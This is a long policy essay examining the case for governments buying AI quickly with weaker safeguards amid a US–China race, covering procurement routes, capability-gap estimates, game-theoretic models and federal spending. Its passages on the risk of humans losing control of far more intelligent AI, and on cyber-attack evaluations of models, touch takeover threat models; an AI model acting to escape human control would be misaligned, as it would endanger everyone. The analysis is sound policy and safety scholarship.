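# Government demand for AI and the race argument for weaker safeguards

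## The argument for buying fast and safeguarding less

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to run public services, do office work and improve weapons, and they buy much of it from private companies. The race argument is that a state should buy and deploy AI quickly, and accept weaker safeguards, because its rivals are moving fast. The state is usually the United States, and the rival is nearly always China.

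Phillips (2026), in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, calls the fear of a Chinese lead the main argument against regulation. Donald Trump made a brief version of this argument in September 2026, when a reporter asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he also thought that winning would help with the technology's risks. A day earlier, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

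Companies make the argument too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article that opposes the argument, collects examples. OpenAI, for instance, told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that AI laws in individual American states could undermine national security. The US Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, wrote in its January AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend.

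### How a government buys AI

Private firms own most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. A government that wants one of these models therefore takes a licence, which is permission to use someone else's intellectual property within a stated scope. The contract sets the price, what the supplier delivers and what each side may do. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit office, divides the process into three phases. The agency first works out what it needs and invites offers, then compares the offers and picks a supplier, and finally oversees the work after the contract is awarded. Some agencies buy AI as a product, such as software, while others buy a service, in which the supplier provides the AI's outputs on a continuing basis.

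An agency's say over the terms depends on how it buys the AI. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), by the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman, describes the American routes. An agency that buys AI as an ordinary commercial product starts from the supplier's standard terms, including its acceptable-use policy. The agency can ask for wider rights, but the supplier has to agree and often wants something in return. Agencies also get AI as an upgrade to office software they already license, or order it from a catalogue negotiated by the General Services Administration (GSA), the central purchasing body, and in both cases they largely inherit the terms. Under the ordinary purchasing rules, an agency has the most room to set terms when it negotiates a contract from scratch, but this takes longer. "Other transaction" agreements fall outside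 those rules and contain whatever terms the two sides agree on. The Pentagon used them in 2025 for deals worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

The quick commercial routes also give the government the least control over the terms it signs. Tillipman argues that they make it hard for an agency to get audit rights, data protection or a way out of dependence on one supplier. Pooling demand may help with price. GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Forces Agencies to Rethink Federal Procurement* describes how the GSA's OneGov programme negotiates discounts for the whole government at once. GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* would give the government more control over terms, because the government's clause would override the supplier's policies wherever the two conflict.

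### Three kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is any check that people put in place to reduce harm from AI. Different groups create safeguards, but people who make the race argument tend to treat them all as a single source of delay.

**Supplier limits** are an AI company's own rules on how customers may use its models, and the refusals that enforce them. Companies set these limits through contracts and technical controls. Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI accepted a clause allowing the government "any lawful use" of its models, but says it keeps "full discretion" over the classifiers (programs that screen requests) running on its own cloud. Tillipman notes that the published text doesn't settle whether the clause or OpenAI's discretion would prevail if a classifier blocked a lawful use.

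**Agency checks** are the testing, approval and human oversight a government body applies before and while it uses a system. A typical check is the authorisation to operate, a security sign-off a system needs before it goes into service.

**Regulation** means legal duties on those who develop or deploy AI, whoever the customer is. Examples include licensing, mandatory disclosure and compulsory red-teaming (tests in which people attack a model to find its faults).

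Agency checks, regulation and supplier limits affect speed differently. An agency check delays one agency, while regulation can delay a model for every customer in the country. Supplier limits mostly cause no delay, because they rule out particular uses and leave the rest as fast as before. Evidence that security approvals take too long is therefore not evidence against a supplier's ban on surveillance or a disclosure law.

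Supplier and government safeguards also depend on each other. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's strategy, observes that an "any lawful use" clause moves responsibility for managing risk from the supplier to the government. An agency that takes on that responsibility while cutting its own testing weakens both sets of safeguards.

### Three races

The word "race" covers at least three competitions.

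The first race is between companies, which compete for customers and investors and to build the next model. Much of the talk is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches capable people at nearly all mental work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces the view that the real AGI race is among companies, most of them American.

States also compete over capability, meaning whose firms have the best models. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead in capability over China at six to nine months and warned that the US could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

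The United States and China also compete over adoption, meaning who puts AI to work in armies, offices and factories. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that Washington is preparing for a sprint to AGI when it faces a "diffusion marathon". Chinese developers seem to be preparing for the marathon. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, they put more weight on cheap models, wide use and AI in physical machines, partly because American export controls leave them short of chips. America's four largest cloud companies, meanwhile, have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* divides the competition further, into five races. It separates military from economic adoption, and adds a contest to supply the world's AI infrastructure and a "race to the bottom" on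 safety that both countries should want to avoid.

Government purchasing affects adoption directly, at least within the state itself. It affects capability only indirectly, through the money and data that suppliers gain from public contracts. A narrow gap between American and Chinese models therefore doesn't show that a welfare office must buy its document-search tool this month. The company race is an even weaker reason, because a rule that binds every firm selling in a country doesn't necessarily put any of them behind its competitors there. A national case for dropping the rule has to rest on one of the other two races.

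### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument for buying fast and safeguarding less has five premises:

1. Rivals are close and racing.
2. Falling behind them would be very costly.
3. State purchasing speeds national progress.
4. Safeguards cost significant time.
5. That time is worth more than the risk the safeguards remove.

Two critiques identify many of the same premises. Abiri finds three hidden assumptions in the case for deregulation: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safeguards cause enough delay to matter, and that arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find four in the case for racing to AGI: that AGI is feasible soon; that whoever alone controls it gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate everyone else; that a nation's security depends on who that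 is; and that some other actor is racing or probably will. Neither list includes premise 3 because neither work is about purchasing, but an official who cites the race as a reason to buy still needs that premise.

Premises 1 and 2 are in slight tension. If a rival can close a gap in months, the race is tight, but a lead is also short-lived and so worth less. Defenders of the argument reply that AI systems may come to do much of the work of AI research, with each generation speeding up the next, so a lead of a few months at the right moment could become a very large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this reply fairly before attacking it. Defenders also give two other reasons for speed. The benefits of advanced AI would arrive sooner, and safety research may itself need more capable systems, both to study and to help with the work. If it does, delay would improve safety less than it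 is supposed to.

The argument depends most on premise 5. In the version Abiri criticises, this premise holds that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than *any* risk reduction from near-term oversight. That is a far stronger claim than saying some safeguards aren't worth the delay, and a defender of the race argument doesn't need to make it.

### Buying more without safeguarding less

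Premises 1 to 3 support the conclusion that the state should buy more AI, sooner. A conclusion about safeguards also requires premises 4 and 5, and someone can consistently accept the first three premises while rejecting either of these.

Many people who want the government to buy AI faster also want to keep safeguards. In The Cipher Brief's *Are We Positioned to Win the Race for AI Supremacy?*, a former senior CIA executive calls the procurement system America's "Achilles' heel" in the race with China, and wants purchases that take two years to take two months "without sacrificing oversight". The essay's complaints are about rigid procedure and bidding costs that keep small firms out, and fixing those requires no cut in testing. Kahl and Mitre want the Pentagon to absorb AI faster and also want Washington to work with Beijing on safety. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*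 goes further, arguing that wide adoption depends on public trust, which would make some safeguards a condition of speed. Even the Trump administration's directives of June 2026, which call for faster adoption of advanced AI, take what Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes as a more cautious stance.

The case for buying AI quickly supports weakening a safeguard only when that safeguard is delaying a purchase. The state then has to weigh the faster purchase against the protection it would lose.

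### Pricing the trade

Loosening a safeguard pays only if

**added chance of keeping the lead × value of the lead > added chance of serious failure × loss from that failure.**

The test applies to each safeguard separately. Scrapping a duplicate form adds almost nothing to the chance of failure, so even a tiny gain in speed justifies it. A much larger gain would be needed to justify scrapping the only check that would catch a dangerous fault.

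Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state has a 60 percent chance of keeping a lead worth 100 units and a 2 percent chance of a serious AI failure that would do 200 units of harm. Loosening a safeguard raises the chance of keeping the lead to 63 percent and the chance of a failure to 4 percent. The expected gain is 0.03 × 100 = 3 units and the added expected harm is 0.02 × 200 = 4 units, so the state should keep the safeguard.

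Fairly small changes to these numbers reverse the conclusion. With the other numbers held fixed, loosening safeguards is worthwhile if it lifts the chance of leading above 64 percent, if the lead is worth more than about 133 units, if the chance of failure rises to less than 3.5 percent, or if a failure does less than 150 units of harm. Trump's suggestion that winning would help with the risks is a reason to raise the value of the lead, but in this example the value would have to rise by more than a third.

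The calculation so far assumes that the rival doesn't respond. If the rival also loosens its safeguards and gets the same benefit, the state's chance of leading falls back to 60 percent, while its chance of failure stays at 4 percent. The state still bears the loss of 4 units but gains nothing, however valuable the lead is, because loosening its safeguards no longer raises its chance of leading.

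The table shows the state's overall score in each case, which is the chance of leading times the value of leading, minus the chance of failure times the loss from failure. The last column shows the score for a milder failure, with a loss of 100.

| Who loosens | Chance of leading | Chance of failure | Score if failure costs 200 | Score if failure costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 2% | 56 | 58 |
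| This state only | 63% | 4% | 55 | 59 |
| Both | 60% | 4% | 52 | 56 |
| Rival only | 57% | 2% | 53 | 55 |

If a failure means a loss of 200, the state does better by keeping its safeguard, whatever the rival does. If the loss is 100, the state does better by loosening the safeguard, whatever the rival does, but if both loosen, each ends up with 56 instead of the 58 it would get if both kept their safeguards. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute the same structure to the case for racing, and formal game models of AI competition cover it in more detail.

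The result then depends largely on whether the rival would have loosened its safeguards anyway. If so, matching it regains the 3 points of lead that the state would otherwise lose, and the original comparison of 3 points against the loss from failure applies again. If the rival loosens only because it saw the state do so, the state gains nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes rivals more likely to race by persuading them that restraint is hopeless. They take no position on what a state should do about a rival that is certain to race regardless, a case they consider unrealistic. If the rival would otherwise hold back, and the failure is the milder one in the table, loosening is worthwhile only if the chance of provoking the rival is below one in three.

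All of this assumes that each state suffers only from its own failures. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the gravest failure would be humans losing control of AI far more intelligent than they are, which would endanger everyone regardless of whose system it was. For such failures, this state also bears the rival's extra 2 points of risk, so at a loss of 200, mutual loosening leaves it about 8 units worse off instead of 4.

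## Whether rival states are racing, and what a lead is worth

In the worked example above, a state had a 60 percent chance of keeping its lead, and the lead was worth 100 units. The real figures depend on how far ahead the United States is, whether China is trying to overtake it, and what either country could do with a lead.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Most measurements of the American lead over China estimate how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. A common tool for this is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI. It uses scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, on a single scale. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The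 gap ranged from four to 14 months.

In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. More careful estimates found that it had shrunk but not vanished. The blogger scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) put K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, and the AI newsletter Interconnects guessed three to five months. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from a Washington think tank, gave K3 158 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, its strongest American rival at the time, 163.

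The American frontier has since advanced. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, 16 points above K3. At the frontier's pace since September 2024, which Epoch AI measured at 14 points a year, that would be a lead of almost 14 months, but the actual lead is probably shorter because the frontier has risen faster in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points early in the year, which amounted to only four months rather than the nearly seven implied by the older pace.

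A better measure of the American lead is the time since American models reached the level of the best Chinese model. By scaling01's estimate, they reached K3's level in February or early March 2026. If no Chinese model had passed K3 by early November, the gap was then eight to nine months. It may be shorter now, since Chinese firms have kept releasing models, including Z.AI's GLM-5.4 on 23 November.

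CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a similar figure for an earlier model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. It put V4 about eight months behind in April. CAISI treats models as students sitting an exam. The chance that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).**

CAISI then converts capability to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so if V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

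On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 appeared only about two months behind. CAISI found that V4 scored 74 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software tasks, close to GPT-5.5's 81 percent. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. The private result deserves more weight because developers can tune a model to public tests, intentionally or not. CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

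The gap also depends heavily on the task. The Decoder reports that K3 ranked first in web-page coding based on human preferences, but scored only about 39 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where some American models score close to 90. K3 was also well behind in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry of Epoch AI found that the top open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on cyber skills.

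Some headlines give the gap as a percentage. Business Today (2026) reported that in March Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent and called it "effectively closed." China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October. These figures are hard to interpret, because K3 also won in web-page coding by just under 3 percent (1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631), and The Decoder called that margin wide.

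### What the measurements miss

Public rankings leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. China has hidden models too. Carlos Perez, a security executive quoted by The Cipher Brief (2026), says outsiders therefore have "limited visibility into their true capabilities" and that the real gap could be smaller or larger than it looks.

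The usual figure is also backward-looking. To judge whether a delay would let a rival catch up, a government needs a forecast of how long the rival will take to match today's best model. scaling01's forecast was longer than the backward-looking gap. Extending the trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, scaling01 estimated that one of them would match Mythos Preview roughly 8.6 to 8.8 months after its release, with a plausible range of about 6.6 to 12.5 months.

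In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The technique is standard, but American firms forbid competitors to use it on their models. Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of drawing at least 44.8 million exchanges from Claude, many of them through fraudulent accounts. SCSP, which compiles these accusations, notes that nobody has independently verified the counts and that benchmark scores can't show whether gains come from distillation or from China's own engineering advances. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

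If distillation matters much, some of the American effort to go faster also speeds up China, and a lead depends on how well companies guard their models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that better defences against distillation had helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5.

A country's strength also depends partly on how many copies of a model it can run, which benchmarks don't measure because they test one copy at a time. China is short of advanced chips. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times' sources, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses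 that access entirely. Export controls and better protection against distillation can lengthen a lead without loosening safeguards. Anyone who defends loosening them has to show what it would add to these measures.

### What China's government is trying to do

China's official policy is mostly about using AI widely. The State Council, China's cabinet, set it out in August 2025 in its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "AI Plus" Initiative*. The council wants AI used in science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. Its target for the uptake of AI agents and AI-equipped devices is more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The council set no date for reaching AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

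Other official statements are more competitive. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of 2017 aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Cipher Brief reports that American intelligence agencies concluded in March 2026 that Beijing wants to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing "general" AI, but the Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose models.

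Xi Jinping stated the military aim explicitly in his report to the 2022 party congress, where he called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces. The Cipher Brief describes China's drone programmes, its work on swarms, and a system of government that lets Beijing draw civilian AI firms into military modernisation.

The evidence that states are racing to build superintelligence is much weaker. Some Chinese companies do talk about it; Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it his company's ultimate goal in September 2025. But Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race nor public behaviour by Beijing that looks like an attempt to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that the claim that China is racing to superintelligence comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". Washington cleared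 about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but none of the chips had arrived by the time of The Cipher Brief's article, because Beijing was steering its firms towards domestic suppliers. If Beijing expected superintelligence to decide everything within a couple of years, it would probably have let those companies buy the chips.

Public documents can't rule out a secret programme, and a preference for Chinese chips could also be preparation for a longer contest. Still, premise 1 is best supported for competition between companies, military use and economic adoption, and least supported for the claim some people cite, that the Chinese state is sprinting.

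### Two views of what a lead is worth

On one view, a lead is worth most at the point where AI takes over most AI research and so speeds up its own development. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a Harvard student debate in which the "pro" team drew the policy conclusion that the country must not slow down while it writes proper laws, because technological inferiority is the worst danger.

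If AI sped up AI research, a lead could become decisive without growing in months. According to scaling01, the length of software task that AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a developer with a six-month lead has AI that can complete tasks 2.8 times as long as its rival's can. If AI research by AI cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would mean tasks 64 times as long. The follower would still reach each level six months later, but in the meantime it would face a far stronger opponent.

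There are already signs of this feedback. After DeepSeek V4 appeared, the Council on Foreign Relations suggested that the gap might be widening because American firms use AI to speed up the development of their next models. To gain a lasting advantage from a few months of great superiority, the leader would have to turn it into something the follower couldn't undo, such as a way to disable the follower's nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues regard the outcome as very hard to predict. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts even by superintelligence, and others who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

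In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues instead that technologies with uses throughout the economy shift power between nations mainly through diffusion, meaning how widely and how well a country uses them, and that this takes decades. His evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States became the stronger economy by spreading machine tools and standardised manufacturing across many industries, helped by a broad supply of trained mechanical engineers. In the late twentieth century, Japan did very well in consumer electronics and semiconductors, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. But the United States spread computers more widely and trained more people to use them, and Japan did not catch up.

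Electricity shows how slow diffusion can be. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but as the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), American factories saw large productivity gains only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around electric motors.

If Ding is right, an eight-month lead in the best model matters little in itself, and so does an eight-month delay. Skills, infrastructure and steady adoption matter much more. China's AI Plus policy then looks like the more serious challenge, and the United States has reason to worry about its own adoption, which Stanford's AI Index ranks 24th in the world, at 28 percent. A state would have good reason to buy AI and train its staff to use it. It would also have reason to drop a rule that kept useful AI out of hospitals for a decade, but not to skip a few months of testing.

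Ding's argument also has a weakness, because it rests on only three historical cases, and in none of them could the technology improve itself. AI also reaches users through computers and networks they already have, and it may do some of the work of reorganising firms around it. The two views disagree mainly about whether AI will soon automate research, and anyone who expects it to will give Ding's history less weight.

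### How fast armed forces can use a lead

The Cipher Brief calls a lead of three to seven months "effectively meaningless" for military purposes, because armed forces need years to absorb AI and gain an advantage in battle. They have to connect a model to old command systems, clean up their data, and train people to use the model and know when to distrust it. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is "the gap between prototype and trusted operational use". He lists auditability and human accountability among the things that close this gap. Both are agency checks, so removing them could slow absorption.

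Estes also argues that once both sides have good enough models, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and has better data, so a rival three months behind can make up the difference. That supports faster military adoption, though not necessarily of the newest model.

The Cipher Brief's claim is too sweeping for cyber operations. A model that can find and exploit software flaws is useful to an attacker almost at once, because it doesn't have to be built into military hardware first. The American lead of six to seven months in cyber skills may therefore be worth more than an equal lead in planning logistics. But such a model is also dangerous if others steal or misuse it, so safeguards on it prevent more harm as well.

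### Spending a lead on safety

Some people who worry about the dangers of AI want a lead so that there is time to slow down for safety. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should compete fiercely now because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, when AI became dangerous, the leader could stop for some months to work on alignment without falling behind, while a country with no lead would have to choose between safety and keeping up with its rivals.

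This is a good argument, and probably the best safety case for racing, but it requires the leader to know roughly how large its lead is. In spring 2026, estimates of DeepSeek V4's lag ranged from about two months, on benchmarks DeepSeek chose, to eight months, according to CAISI. DeepSeek itself conceded "3 to 6 months". An American developer that paused to work on safety for four months would have kept half its lead if CAISI was right, but would have ended up two months behind if the lowest estimate was right. Unreleased models make the lead even harder to estimate, and they will matter more if companies stop releasing their best work.

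A leading state could reply that it doesn't have to use up its whole lead at once. It could pause for a month, look at what the rival has released and decide again. This helps if the rival's progress is visible and fairly steady, but not if the rival can hide a sudden advance or the leading state expects the decisive threshold within weeks.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the leader would use its lead to slow down for safety. Aschenbrenner assumed that Washington would care about safety when the time came, but they see little such concern in the Trump administration. Officials also have an incentive not to slow down, whether they think the lead is small and easily lost or large and worth keeping. Unless a government decides in advance what would make it slow down, and by how much, a promise to do so later doesn't justify much now.

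### The missile gap

The United States has overestimated a rival's lead before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead between continents. American intelligence had little direct evidence about how many such missiles the Soviets would build, so it estimated how many they could build. A National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958 concluded they could have 100 operational intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the belief by boasting about mass production. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

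In September 1961, satellite photographs led US intelligence agencies to cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 intercontinental missile launchers. Later evidence indicated that about four missiles were operational. Although the United States had been ahead all along, it went on to build about a thousand Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union also kept building, and by around 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Historians disagree about how much of this buildup the false alarm caused, since the Cuban crisis of 1962 and domestic politics also pushed both sides to build.

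The missile gap is a poor comparison for China's released models, because anyone can test them, and K3 did narrow the American lead. Most Americans who make the race argument also say that their country is ahead, whereas the missile gap was a claim that it was falling behind. The comparison fits better for claims about what China intends or has not released. As in 1958, analysts often infer that a country has a programme because it could carry one out. Satellites cannot photograph algorithms, so a mistaken estimate about AI could last longer than the three years that the missile gap did.

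### Whether race talk creates the race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even when no one is racing. Leaders who believe they are in a race will be less willing to discuss risks openly or cooperate across borders. Rivals who hear the talk conclude that they might lose, and speed up. Each side then takes the other's response as proof that it was right. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended describing AI instead as a shared task with shared benefits.

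Rendall and colleagues write that China may not be racing to superintelligence now, but could feel compelled to if the American story takes hold. In the worked example with the milder failure, loosening a safeguard was worthwhile only when the chance of provoking a restrained rival was below one in three, and nobody has measured that chance.

One objection is that the competition comes from something other than rhetoric. Companies in both countries have strong commercial reasons to compete, and China adopted its 2030 goal in 2017, before most of today's American race talk. Governments also pay more attention to what a rival does than to what it says. Beijing learns more about American intentions from an export ban on chips than from an interview, and softer language would not hide the ban. Another objection is that announcing a determination to win might discourage a rival instead of provoking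 it.

These replies weaken the claim that talk alone starts a race, but they don't show that talk is harmless. Public language affects which policies a government can defend at home. An official who has spent years telling voters that the country must win no matter what will find it hard to explain a pause. There is still little evidence for the strong version of Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, in which American rhetoric changes Chinese policy. Supporting it would require evidence that Chinese decision-makers changed their plans because of what Americans said.

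### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have kept talking while they compete. At a Beijing summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced plans for a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. He said China would talk "because we are in the lead", which suggests that a state can also use a lead to bargain. But if China talks because the United States leads, Washington has a reason to delay any concession that might endanger that lead.

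After another summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

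Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such commitment in the written statements released after the talks. Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included that promise in their published accounts of the meeting.

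A channel for incidents could help even governments that distrust each other, because it lets one side explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack. It doesn't commit either side to testing its models or slowing down. Washington's new restrictions on overseas computing power took effect in the same month as the Shenzhen talks, and an unwritten promise gives Beijing little reason to trust American restraint.

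## How much AI governments buy, and whether it speeds national progress

The race argument's third premise is that government purchasing speeds national progress. That depends partly on how much AI governments buy compared with everyone else. Most published figures are for contracts rather than payments, so they are easy to misread.

### Federal contracts

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, counted 1,743 new American federal AI contracts dating from September 2023 to March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, which could be worth up to $91.8 billion. The Pentagon accounted for $90.7 billion of that potential value, or 98.9 percent. The Department of Health and Human Services was second, with $138 million. Of the 441 federal agencies, 413 had no AI contract in the data.

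The researchers searched contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI". This method misses secret contracts and those that describe AI only as machine learning or software. It also counts the full value of contracts in which AI plays a small part. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than $7.2 billion. Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?* estimates that $5.6 billion was committed between 2022 and 2024, which is at least of the same order of magnitude.

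Denford and colleagues had made the same count for two earlier periods. The three periods differ in length, so the table shows obligations per year. It also shows the share of potential value that agencies had committed.

| Period | Contracts | Obligated | Obligated per year | Potential value | Share committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2016 – Jan 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $50 million | $355 million | 74% |
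| Jan 2022 – Sept 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $405 million | $4.6 billion | 15% |
| Sept 2023 – Mar 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $2.9 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

Between the last two periods, total obligations grew almost elevenfold, but the yearly rate grew about sevenfold. Even that figure is approximate, because some of the study's numbers conflict. For example, its 2024 count lists 657 contracts for the Pentagon but only 489 for the whole government.

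Potential value grew much faster than commitments. Most of it is in contracts that price each order separately, so the agency sets a ceiling and then decides how much to buy. A high ceiling costs the agency nothing and avoids renegotiating later. Many of these contracts have years to run, so agencies will probably commit more than 8 percent of the potential value eventually, but they don't have to reach the ceiling. Citing $91.8 billion as federal AI spending overstates the commitments so far by a factor of almost 13.

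### Pentagon ceilings and one-dollar chatbots

The government's best-known purchases of frontier AI are much smaller. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements with four frontier developers, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Even the full $800 million would be less than 1 percent of the potential value in the Brookings study. Anthropic described its agreement as a two-year prototype deal, so it is worth at most an average of $100 million a year. The Pentagon later broke with Anthropic over the company's limits on how its AI could be used.

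Large established contractors hold most of the value in federal AI contracts. Some of them presumably pass money on to frontier developers as licence fees, but the contract data don't show how much.

Civilian agencies got frontier models for almost nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year, GovExec (2025) reported, and Anthropic matched the price. Google charged 47 cents per agency for Gemini, according to GSA (2025), and xAI then undercut all three with a 42-cent GSA agreement for Grok. Michael Rigas, then acting head of GSA, gave the AI race as one reason for the ChatGPT deal, saying that effective government use of AI was "critical to demonstrating we are the world's AI leader".

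Some of these offers have since ended. Since October 2026, agencies have paid for ChatGPT based on usage, at half price, under a new GSA agreement with no minimum order. GSA's current price list, *Buy SI* (SI stands for "super intelligence", the agency's new term for AI), shows Claude at a 40 percent discount until January 2029. Gemini, Grok and the search tool Perplexity are still available for less than 50 cents per agency until February or March 2027.

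At prices like these, spending is a poor measure of use. A deal that gives 50,000 officials a chatbot for a dollar adds one dollar to total spending. GSA says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion, nearly half of what agencies obligated for AI in an average year of the latest period Brookings covered. But agencies might have bought less at full price.

### Britain and China

The best British figures come from the data company Tussell. Piggott's *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (2026) counts 520 AI contracts worth £1.18 billion in 2025, twice the 2024 value. 2026 was already a record year by October, with 554 contracts worth £1.54 billion or £1.59 billion (the tracker gives both totals). These are full contract values, and Computing's *UK government has awarded £573m in AI contracts this year* points out that some deals run for several years. The figures are therefore more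 like the American potential values than the American obligations.

Tussell also searches for keywords, which produces some odd results, such as Hochtief, a German construction company, ranking as the fourth-largest supplier with £300 million. Since 2018 American firms have won £2.28 billion of British public AI contracts and British firms just under £2.2 billion. A country that buys much of its AI abroad may speed up its own public services, but much of any benefit to research occurs in other countries.

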